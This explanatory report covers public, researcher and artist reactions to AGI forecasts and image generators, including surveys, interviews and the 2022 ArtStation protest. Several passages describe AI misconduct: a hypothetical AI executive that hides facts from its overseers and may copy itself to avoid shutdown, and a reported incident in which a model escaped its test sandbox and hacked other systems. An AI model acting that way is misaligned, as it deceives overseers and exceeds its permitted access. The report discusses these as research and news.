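# Reactions to the Prospect of Near-Term AGI and to Image Generators: The Public, AI Researchers and Artists

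## Background: what people were told, what they were shown, and what counts as a reaction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Since 2023, company heads and many researchers have told the public that it may arrive within years. Over roughly the same period, image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, went from a novelty to an everyday tool, and artists found that these programs could imitate them. People who hear the AGI forecast have to decide whether to believe it, whereas an illustrator in 2022 could type a colleague's name into an image generator and see the result.

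### What the forecasts are forecasts of

The term AGI is older than the public argument about it. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could take over nearly any operation that needs human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, unaware of Gubrud's paper. No agreed definition followed. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, while VentureBeat (2025) gave the company's definition as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which is vaguer and arguably more demanding. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a well-educated adult as the standard and tested AI systems in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

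Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about something other than AI that can do most economically valuable work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. Doing every task better and more cheaply than people is a much higher bar than doing most economically valuable work.

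Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It differs from AGI in principle, because the range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In practice, people have blurred the distinction. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas complaining that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Musser adds that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

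A listener can therefore learn very little from a date alone. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. When its median answer was October 2027, the median for the site's sister question, about a "general" system without the "weakly", was July 2032, nearly five years later. The questions differed mainly in the conditions a system must meet, and the stricter conditions are not obviously the right ones. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objects that they include robotic skills, which an AI that could do every desk job might lack, but omit long projects and original scientific insight, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

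Specialists also lose track of which definition a forecast uses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report on this problem. Language models drafted most of the text, and people checked it. One passage mistakenly attaches Grace and colleagues' dates to a looser meaning of HLMI from an earlier survey, in which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical person. The report still offers a good remedy. It suggests asking whether a forecaster means the first working system in a laboratory, its spread into ordinary products, or a measurable change in the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

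### From DALL·E 2 to the calls for a slowdown

Artists had some reason to feel safe. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 4.2% chance that machines could take over the work of fine artists, including illustrators. Then in April 2022 OpenAI's DALL·E 2 produced pictures so good that many people online refused to believe a machine had made them. The developers of Stable Diffusion released their generator to the public that summer, and its images were widespread by early autumn. In *Reflective Equilibrium in a Turbulent Lake*, written early in the dispute over these generators, Sandberg noted that a generated image had already won a state art fair. He also recorded artists' complaints that the pictures were soulless, that they threatened the illustration work many artists rely on for income, and that the developers had trained their systems on artists' pictures without paying them.

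OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Two widely signed open letters followed in 2023, one asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and the other warning that AI posed a risk of extinction. After that, much of what the public was told came from company leaders. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more exact in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He preferred the phrase "powerful AI", which he used for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

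In September 2026 the messages about AGI conflicted. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an association of researchers in the field, pointed out that neither man had offered a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, as NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* recalled.

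On 12 September, five days after Huang's announcement, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed him, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This was the largest of several such calls that year. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) lists an appeal from Anthropic in June, a remark by Altman in late July and a petition by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies. Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when, he said, models were too weak to act coherently on their own. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports his view that the situation is now "totally different". Amodei's second essay proposed principles for legislation.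 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that its opening optimism was more assertion than argument.

People who heard these claims had to judge the speakers too. Company leaders see the next generation of systems first, and 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but they also use their predictions to raise money. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, saw the September appeals as a possible attempt to write regulation in the companies' favour. Someone who dismisses an AGI forecast may therefore be expressing a view about AI, or only about the person who made the forecast, such as Sam Altman.

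As of December 2026, AI systems write much of the code at the leading AI companies and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. In September, OpenAI published a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to AGI Society, which draws on OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then put it into machine-checkable form and verified it. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to take 27 years to solve problems of that kind.

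### How an image generator picks up a style

The developers of an image generator start by collecting captioned pictures from the web, automatically and in enormous numbers. DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and many of their successors are diffusion models, which means that their developers train them to remove noise. The training program takes a picture from the collection and mixes it with random static:

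noisy picture = *a* × original + *b* × noise

The picture is barely speckled at the mildest noise setting, where *a* is close to 1, and only static remains at the harshest, where *a* is close to 0. The program feeds the noisy picture, its caption and the noise setting to a neural network, which estimates the noise. The program compares this estimate with the noise it actually added and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole collection, at every level of noise.

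To make a new picture, the software runs the procedure in reverse. It starts with pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of it, and repeats these steps, typically dozens of times. Broad shapes appear first and detail later. Because the static contained no original picture to recover, the result is a new one, of a kind that the network's training makes likely.

The text does its steering at every one of those steps. A separate component turns the user's description, the prompt, into a list of numbers that the network takes in along with the static. During training the developers leave some captions blank, so the network can estimate the noise with or without words, and the software can then exaggerate the difference:

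estimate used = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Setting *w* above 1 pushes the picture harder towards whatever the words suggest.

An artist's name in a prompt works the same way as the word "sunset". Captions on the web often include the artist's name. If the pictures captioned with one name share a palette, a way of handling light and a subject such as dragons, the name helps the network estimate the noise, and training strengthens the connection between the name and those features. Developers often train the text component on captioned pictures as well, so some of the association can come from there. When a user types the name, each round of noise removal moves the picture towards the shared features, and the exaggeration step makes them more obvious. Users learned by trial and error which names worked best. By the autumn of 2022, Sandberg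 wrote, there were far more pictures in the style of the painter Greg Rutkowski than Rutkowski had made himself. A user can also get an artist's style without typing the name, by training a generator further on a small set of that artist's pictures.

People misunderstand each other about whether the training pictures are still inside the model. Sandberg argued that the finished Stable Diffusion file, at about four gigabytes, has no space for direct copies. That is true of the average picture, but generators can reproduce an image nearly unchanged if it appeared many times in the training collection. He was also right that developers could not simply remove one artist's work afterwards, because its influence is spread thinly through the network's numbers. This matters for understanding the artists' objections, because artists object to different things. Asking permission before collecting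 pictures would answer one objection, but it would not help an illustrator whose clients are happy with a generator trained entirely on other people's work.

### Four things called a reaction

Reports of how people "react" to AI mix up at least four things. A belief is about what will happen, such as AGI arriving by 2035 or an end to magazine commissions. Feelings include dread, excitement, anger and boredom. A policy preference is what someone wants a government or company to do. An act is something the person does, usually at some sacrifice, such as resigning, suing or taking a portfolio offline.

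People's beliefs about AI often don't predict their preferences, and neither reliably predicts what they do. Someone can expect AGI in five years and want it sooner. Someone else can think the whole idea is nonsense and still favour strict rules because of data centres and electricity bills. An illustrator may loathe image generators and use one for a client who insists. The events of 12 September 2026 included several of these kinds of reaction. Amodei stated a belief, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, and a preference for slower development. He also committed to act, by promising to give outside evaluators the access of an employee. Musk said "Dario is right", which required nothing of him. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, implying that he would count only action.

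No single kind of evidence covers all four. An interview or a blog post can show how a person gets from a belief to a feeling, and why that feeling does or doesn't lead to action. But it can't show how common that path is, since people who volunteer their stories may differ from those who stay quiet. Surveys can measure how common a belief or preference is if the sample resembles the population, but the answers depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers in what year HLMI would reach a given probability, and others how probable it would be by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Surveys can also miss salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds when nobody is asking, because the questions bring up a subject they may not have thought about for months.

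In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different texts, so they can attribute an average difference in the answers to the text. They usually learn only the effect of one passage a few minutes after someone read it. Records of conduct, such as resignations, court filings, sales and uploads, show what people did when their actions had consequences for them. But researchers then have to guess why people acted, and often who acted. If illustrators' earnings fall, for example, the records may reflect their clients' choices.

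Experiments are better suited to studying reactions to forecasts than to tools. Researchers can randomly assign people to read that AGI is close, but they cannot find a comparison group of working illustrators for whom image generators do not exist. Records of conduct are more useful for studying reactions to tools. An image generator already on the market changes what people buy, sell and sue over, while someone who believes an AGI forecast may have no obvious way to act on it.

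## Conversations: what people say when told that AGI may come soon

In 2026 an AI safety campaigner travelled from Chicago to Berkeley by bicycle and train, stopping to interview strangers about where AI was heading. The interviewees were whoever was around and willing to talk, such as the city clerk of Danville, Iowa, a town of about 900 people. Almost none of them knew what current systems could do. They didn't pay for a chatbot and had never heard of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

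People who didn't know the tools still found the forecast believable. Most already thought that the best AI was smarter than they were and that AGI had arrived or nearly had. They readily accepted that AI could improve itself and that superintelligence might follow in ten or twenty years. When the campaigner asked what would happen then, they usually said it would be pretty scary. Few had thought about life in ten years' time until someone asked, and the campaigner had led them to this answer through a chain of questions, each of which assumed the previous answer was right.

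People said extinction sounded possible, often with a film in mind, but showed little emotion about it. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a British trial that March also found that extinction was the least effective of several AI harms at making people willing to act.

One question did upset people. The campaigner asked them to imagine a world in which machines have automated everything, the welfare system looks after everyone, and people can still work if they like but nobody needs them to. Most disliked this intensely, and many found it worse than extinction. The campaigner would have been happy to live in such a world and was surprised by the answers, which makes them more believable than the rest, because interviewers are less likely to prompt answers they don't expect. However, the campaigner had asked people to judge whether extinction was possible, but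 to picture themselves being useless, and picturing something usually stirs more feeling than judging its likelihood.

### Telling family and friends

George Rosenfeld (2026) wrote *A personal letter on transformative AI* to explain his job to people he loves. He helps run the catastrophic-risk programme at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker. He had worked on AI risk for two years, but it was only in the few months before writing the letter that he began to feel in his gut that transformative AI was likely and perhaps close. After that, he found it hard to spend Passover with his family without mentioning it.

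In his letter, he concedes to doubters that his view is a minority one, that it sounded like science fiction to him too, and that he doesn't yet find AI very useful in his own work. He asks his readers to look at the trend instead, and compares the moment to February 2020, just before COVID-19 disrupted daily life. He writes that holding these views without sharing them felt "strange, and lonely". The letter gives only his side of the conversation, as his family's came later.

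Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, has written about how friends respond to such news. When they ask what he has been working on, he gives a bleak account, and the bleaker it gets, the kinder they become. This annoys him, because they treat his state of mind as the problem when he wants to talk about AI. He has tried changing the subject, which feels like a wasted opportunity, and sticking to solutions, but friends who don't believe in the problem ask about China, Trump and market forces until he runs out of answers. He has also told them outright that they are talking past each other, and at least once the conversation turned sour.

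Häggström later concluded that much of the friction came from his friends' condescension, which they could hardly avoid. He imagined a religious friend asking him for advice about a sibling who, the friend believed, would burn in hell for being in a same-sex relationship, and thought that he too would struggle not to condescend. Friends who think the forecast is false can argue or be nice about it, and they mostly choose to be nice.

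### The usual replies

Some replies come up often, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives a rough idea of which are common. The research group asked 1,101 American adults about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It then sorted the written reasons of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and one answer could count under several.

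| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| It's science fiction | 2.9% |

These are shares of the dissenters, in a sample not weighted to match the population. In larger surveys, most Americans agreed with the letter. People may also have come up with their stated reasons after forming their opinion.

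*Other problems are more urgent.* The letter made this reply easy by naming two other problems that compete for attention, and many people answered that AI was not as bad as nuclear war. Others brought up climate change unprompted. Among dissenters, 43.3% of those younger than the median age gave a reason of this kind, compared with 27.8% of the older half. The objection is reasonable, because governments can deal with only so much at once and climate change is already doing damage. In *Handling Common Reactions*, the campaign group ControlAI coaches its supporters to respond that nobody has to choose, but ministers' time and public money are limited. A better answer is that safety research and international agreements take years, so if AGI is five years away, the work has to start now, even if something else does more harm this year.

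That answer only works on someone who accepts the five-year forecast, and many of the dissenters objected to that forecast. One wrote in 2023 that AI might be worth worrying about in a few years, but that for the moment it was just taking information and rewriting it. AI systems now do far more than that, so that person has reason to reconsider.

*Earlier alarms came to nothing.* Noah Wilson, who spent months pressing the subject on his friends and family, heard this objection constantly. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents had raised such an alarm in 1984, in a research paper about how AI would destroy humanity. People who can't assess a technology themselves can reasonably go by the record, which is full of false alarms. But the record couldn't include human extinction, because no one would be left to write it down. Wilson had some success with two answers: no law of nature guarantees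 that humans will survive, and the world reduced the danger from nuclear weapons partly because so many people worried about it. Telling people that experts were concerned persuaded only some of them.

People make the same reply about jobs, where it is harder to dismiss because the history is so consistent. Farm workers and bank tellers did find other work. Rosenfeld accepts this, but argues that a machine better than people at every job would leave them nothing to move to, except perhaps work that customers want a human to do. If AI takes over most tasks but not all, though, the historical pattern may well hold.

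Very few of the people who wrote answers for Rethink Priorities dismissed the idea as science fiction, although campaigners hear this reply often enough to prepare for it. The researchers counted only explicit mentions, so someone who merely called the idea far-fetched would not appear under this theme. The reply has a sensible basis, since films make a scenario vivid without making it any more likely. ControlAI suggests responding with a list of experts who wrongly called computers or aircraft impossible. The list includes a remark about a world market for five computers, attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM, though historians have never traced it to him. Even with accurate quotations, such a list proves little unless it also includes the things experts called impossible that never happened.

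A real event seems to persuade people more than warnings do. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, and conservatives were unmoved. Before the second round, news came out that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test a model, and had hacked other systems. This became known as the Hugging Face incident. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission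 that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Participants also mentioned more films than in the first round, from *2001* to *Terminator*, but now they used them to grasp the danger.

A related reply is that AI is only a machine that does what people program it to do, and that someone can turn it off if it misbehaves. Wilson answered that a system needs only a goal, not feelings, to cause trouble, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and has more resources. He thought this explanation often worked.

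Some people reply that nothing can be done, because companies and countries are racing, whoever stops will lose to someone who doesn't, and ordinary citizens have no influence over any of them. We can't tell from Rethink Priorities' figures how common this reply is, because it comes mostly from people who accept the danger, and the researchers sorted only the answers of those who rejected the letter. Häggström concedes that his friends' questions about China and market forces are extremely difficult. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men also worried that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself. Yet most of them favoured a binding international agreement, which would at least address that worry.

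Politicians have been easier to persuade than the fatalists expect. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. People had warned the group that no lawmaker would support a statement as strongly worded as theirs, but García Martínez reports that about one in three did. Supporting a statement is still much easier than passing a law.

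One blogger has talked about AI for years with colleagues in design, journalism and personnel, with musicians, teachers and military officers, and with a father who used to write software. Most are nodding within five minutes, but afterwards they go back to their lives. The blogger guesses that 1 or 2% make any real change.

They may have a point. Saving money makes sense if AGI will cause mass unemployment, but less so if it will make everything cheap. A student who abandons a medical degree because of a forecast gives up a lot if AGI arrives ten years later than predicted. Rosenfeld accordingly keeps most of his suggestions to his family modest, asking them to read more, form their own views, and prepare to speak to friends or write to a political representative, though he also mentions changing careers. The less demanding suggestions make sense even for someone who gives AGI only a small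 chance of arriving soon, but they are also easy to put off.

### What AI researchers said in 2022

AI researchers had their own set of replies, which Vael Gates, then at Stanford, recorded shortly before the subject became well known. *Risks from Advanced AI* (Gates, 2022) describes video interviews with 86 researchers between 2 February and 4 March 2022, at least a month before the release of DALL·E 2 and most of a year before ChatGPT. Gates found them by writing to people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and left risk out of the invitation so as not to attract only those who cared about it. Another 11 interviews, five of them with people chosen because they seemed especially worth asking, brought the total to 97.

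Gates asked when AI would have the mental abilities to do something like a chief executive's job. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that this would happen. Of those, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years and 18% said more than 200, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer.) About a fifth said it would never happen, most often because they didn't see current progress leading to it, a reason that later progress has weakened. Others thought that human creativity was special, that intelligence needs a body, or that scientists would first have to understand the brain. Gates replied that evolution had produced intelligence in humans, and that human engineers often work more efficiently than evolution does.

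The researchers then heard two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. Nobody knows how to write that instruction precisely enough for a machine. The second argument was that such a system will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. In the example, the AI notices that some of its plans fail because people step in, so it leaves the awkward facts out of its memo to them. It does this because it needs to stay in operation to do its job, not because it wants to survive for its own sake.

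At some point in the interview, the first argument persuaded 55 of the 95 people who responded to it, and the second persuaded 55 of 91. But 58 people also rejected the first argument at some point, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it within an hour. Many were thinking the arguments through for the first time. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the field that works on this problem.

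Those who rejected the first argument often said that developers would solve the problem in their normal work, or would test systems before releasing them. Some pointed out that humans don't share one another's values either. Gates answered that most people have far less power than an advanced AI might, and are much more like each other than an AI would be like them. Researchers who rejected the second argument said that nobody would design a system's goals that way, or that people would supervise the system and could physically stop it. Gates thought that a system as clever as its supervisors might deceive them, or copy itself elsewhere before they could stop it. Gates was more sympathetic to researchers who said it was too early to predict how future systems would fail, and agreed that nothing like this happened in the systems of 2022.

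Both the researchers and Rethink Priorities' dissenters trusted people to stay in control, but for different reasons. Members of the public often supposed that a computer can only follow its program. The researchers knew this was wrong and relied instead on testing and good engineering. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against both views, and especially against relying on testing, because the model escaped from a test environment.

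Gates emailed 86 interviewees five or six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and twelve said it had led them to do something new at work. None of those twelve had said during the interview that they might be interested in working on alignment; they had either said no or never answered the question. Researchers who had not accepted the first argument were also more likely to report a lasting effect. The numbers are small, but what people said in the interview did not predict well what they did afterwards.

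### Who was asking

Nearly everyone who recorded these conversations wanted the other person to come away worried. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates compares the work to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, however strong the arguments are. Gates thought being friendly, knowing the field and having a Stanford job helped. To avoid frustrating sceptics, Gates was less likely to ask them whether they would work on alignment, so the answers to that question come disproportionately from people who already partly agreed.

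Some people who seem to agree are only being polite. Wilson ended his account by thanking friends and relatives who had listened for months, including any who were "too polite to tell me to stop". Others agree but understand the words differently from the speaker. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer with about 160 hours of canvassing experience describes campaigning in New York in 2026 for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favours AI safety laws. AI drew more interest than any issue had in earlier campaigns, and about 90% of the voters the volunteer spoke to stayed for the full conversation about it. The volunteer told them that "we could lose control over" AI. A reader objected that most people already feel they have no control over AI, because employers, companies and governments are the ones using it, and that few voters would take the phrase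 to mean machines seizing power.

Published accounts are also selective, since people rarely write up a conversation in which someone shrugged and changed the subject. The campaigner who crossed the country also posted short videos of the interviews, and complained that videos had to be provocative to get views. The most popular clip showed a green-haired passer-by talking about China.

People can be alarmed about AI without a campaigner in front of them. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 American adults answered questions aloud into a microphone that spring. One question quoted an AI executive's forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition, and a smaller group said things had already gone too far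 to stop. Everyone heard the forecast, so the survey can't show how much of the fear came from it and how much people already felt.

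## Artists' own accounts and protests since 2022

In the autumn of 2022 Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, received an email about a Reddit post. A user called MysteryInc152 had trained Stable Diffusion further on 32 of her illustrations and published the resulting model for anyone to download. People could use it to generate pictures in her style by adding "holliemengert artstyle" to their description. Andy Baio, a technology writer, interviewed both Mengert and MysteryInc152 for *Invasive Diffusion* (2022).

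Until that summer Mengert had been fairly safe from imitation, because a generator could imitate only artists whose pictures appeared often in its training data. DreamBooth removed this protection by training a generator further on as few as three pictures, which it ties to a new word in the prompt. Google's researchers announced the method on 26 August 2022 but kept the code private, citing possible misuse. Eleven days later an engineer at Amazon's cloud business released a version for Stable Diffusion. Baio tried it on 30 photographs of himself, which took about 20 minutes and cost 40 cents.

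MysteryInc152 was Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student in Canada. He wanted to make comic books, which would have taken him years to do alone, even if he could draw. He hadn't known Mengert's work until he helped another Reddit user who was getting poor results from it. He improved the set of pictures, rented a processor for two and a half hours and spent less than $2.

Mengert said that she would have refused if he had asked. She couldn't have given permission for some of the pictures anyway, because she had drawn them for Disney and Penguin Random House, which own them. She also thought the imitation was poor. It reproduced her colours and brush textures but missed the expressions and likeable characters that clients hire her for. She was bothered most by having her name on it. These complaints conflict, because a better imitation would have misrepresented her less but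 threatened her work more.

Kalu thought he was acting legally, because nobody can copyright a style and he expected courts to treat the training as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. On Reddit he had argued that training a model on one artist's work was no worse than using Stable Diffusion at all, since anyone who used it was helping to destroy the industry. When Baio asked whether artists should have a say, Kalu conceded that this case was different because "it directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

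The next day Baio told Kalu how Mengert felt. Kalu said that was fair enough, and two minutes later he renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she had no connection with it. This addressed the use of her name but not the training, which she would have refused to allow. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic artist James Daly III.

### Isn't that how people learn?

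One of Baio's readers asked what was wrong with this, since human artists also look at pictures and make new ones under their influence. Sandberg likewise argued in 2022 that if we let people learn by imitation, we may have to let AI do it too. Goh Wei Choon, an illustrator in Singapore, rejects the comparison in CNA Lifestyle's *AI can make art in seconds*. He says artists transform what they borrow through their own experience and judgement.

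Goh's answer isn't quite enough, because plenty of human illustrators imitate without transforming much, and nobody demands that they forget what they learned. A better answer is that the tool allows imitation on a much larger scale. A student learning to draw like Mengert would need years of practice and could then take on only so many jobs, whereas Kalu needed an afternoon, and thousands of people could use his file at once. Sandberg saw part of this problem. Cartoonists, painters and designers had each worked out their own customs about tracing, borrowing and giving credit, and then one tool reached all of them at the same time, before any could adapt.

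Another of Baio's readers argued that a developer cannot build the product without the pictures, so the developer should ask for them and pay, as with any other material. On this view, it doesn't matter how closely the training resembles human learning or whether the finished file contains any pictures.

Imitation of a personal style is a separate grievance. Sarah Andersen, who draws comics about her own life, described it in *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* (2022). Before image generators existed, far-right users had rewritten the text of her cartoons in lettering she found a convincing match for her handwriting, but they had to forge each cartoon individually. Andersen felt that the generators had reduced her life's work to an algorithm and taken the humanity out of it, a complaint that paying her for the pictures would not obviously resolve.

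### The Colorado prize and the camera

Jason Allen ran a company that makes tabletop games, and in 2022 he wanted to see how the new generators compared with the artists he commissioned. He made hundreds of pictures with Midjourney, a commercial generator, had a shop print one on canvas, and entered it in the Colorado State Fair as the work of "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The picture won the $300 prize for emerging digital artists. The two judges had not known that Midjourney was an AI program, but both later said they would have chosen the picture anyway, according to *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* (Roose, 2022).

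Many artists accused Allen of something close to cheating, though he had broken no rule. Others defended him, saying that using a generator was no different from using Photoshop and that finding the right prompt takes creativity. Allen told artists to get used to the technology: "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." He sympathised with those who feared for their jobs, but said they should blame the companies that replaced them, not the technology.

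At the next year's fair, the organisers now required artists to disclose any use of a generator, which Allen called a discriminatory mark. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023), 19 of the 55 digital entries used AI. One of them took third place in the professional division, but people who hadn't used AI won both divisions. A few dozen entries at one fair are too few to show how good the generators were.

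People who think artists will come to accept image generators usually cite photography. Roose recalls that many painters recoiled from the camera, and that the poet and critic Charles Baudelaire called photography "art's most mortal enemy". Painting survived, photography became an art, and the complaints now look silly.

The comparison with photography is a good answer to the claim that art itself is about to die, which one Twitter user made about Allen's prize, but it offers much less reassurance to an illustrator worried about next year's rent. Painting survived photography's arrival in 1839, but within a few decades few people still paid for a painted miniature portrait, and many miniature painters had become photographers or were colouring photographs by hand. Baudelaire's fears proved wrong, but he was a poet complaining about public taste, so his error is little evidence about whether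 miniaturists' fears were also wrong.

Photography still needed someone to operate the camera, and miniaturists could learn to do it, but an illustrator's clients can type prompts themselves. María Luisa Sánchez Ocaña, a Spanish illustrator with decades of experience, told El Español's *Inteligencia artificial y el futuro de los ilustradores* (2026) that good illustrators can use AI better than any client because they know what to ask for. She has still lost clients, since those who find a generic picture good enough have no reason to pay her for a better one.

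The comparison with photography fails completely on consent, because a camera would work just as well if nobody had ever painted. The digital artist RJ Palmer made this point in August 2022, writing that the new AI was different because it was "explicitly trained on current working artists". In *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It’s starting now* (2022), an essay for the Los Angeles Times, the New York illustrator Molly Crabapple compared image generators to the self-acting spinning mule, which British factory owners commissioned in 1825 to break the power of striking workers. Her comparison fits the loss of work better than photography does, but it also misses the problem of consent, because the mule wasn't trained on the spinners' work.

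The strongest argument for the tools is that they let more people make pictures. Kalu could start on his comic. Sandberg illustrated his own role-playing games by combining the styles of two painters and a film director, and pointed out that blogs that could never afford an illustrator would now have pictures. No artist loses a commission to those pictures. But the same program is available to people who do commission artists, as Allen did, and an artist cannot object to one use without objecting to the other.

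### Buried under the copies

Greg Rutkowski paints dragons and wizards in a classical style for games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. By September 2022, people had used his name in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion pictures. Picasso's and Leonardo's names had each been used in around 2,000 or fewer. *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), from MIT Technology Review, gives several reasons why his name was so popular. He had put a lot of work online, an earlier generator had offered his name as an example, and he had added English descriptions to his pictures, which help blind people and are also ideal training captions.

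At first he thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for one of his own pieces and found pictures with his name on them that he hadn't made. "It's been just a month," he said. "What about in a year?" He thought the practice was starting to threaten artists' careers, though he didn't blame the people typing his name, for whom it was "a cool experiment".

Stability AI, which built Stable Diffusion, advised artists who wanted their pictures removed to contact LAION, the German non-profit that had compiled the collection. One painter's manager had already written to Stability AI and received no reply. Rutkowski and other artists asked the company to take their work out of its models. Harrison Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that someone then built a generator specifically to imitate Rutkowski. Once a company has released a model that anyone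 can train further, it can no longer keep an artist's work out of it.

In December, other artists came to share Rutkowski's worry about being buried. Early that month, generated pictures began to appear on the front page of ArtStation, a portfolio site owned by Epic Games where art directors in games and film look for people to hire. On December 5, the Bulgarian artist Alexander Nanitchkov complained on Twitter that the generators stole from hundreds of thousands of artists and photographers. His picture of a crossed-out "AI" became the protest's emblem. Artists began posting it to their portfolios on December 13, and by the next day thousands had done so, filling nearly all of the site's page of popular work.

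The protesters posted the same picture but did not all want the same thing. In 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*, Jon Neimeister, who led 2D art on the game *Smite*, said that generated pictures didn't belong on ArtStation without proper tags and filters, because art directors would leave if such pictures filled the site. Jessie Lam, a storyboard artist, wanted them banned outright. Andrew Menjivar of Blizzard Entertainment called the technology theft. Dan Eder loved playing with Midjourney but found it "beyond disrespectful" to display its output beside work that had taken hundreds of hours.

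ArtStation replied that it did not want to become a gatekeeper that stifled AI research, and artists reposted the emblem with the words "Round Two, You're Not Listening". According to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022), the site introduced a "NoAI" tag on the 16th, meant to keep tagged work out of training datasets. Artists had to add it to their pictures one at a time, and many wanted it on by default. Even that would have addressed only the issue of consent, and Neimeister's art directors would still have had to search through the generated pictures.

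### Disputes in 2026

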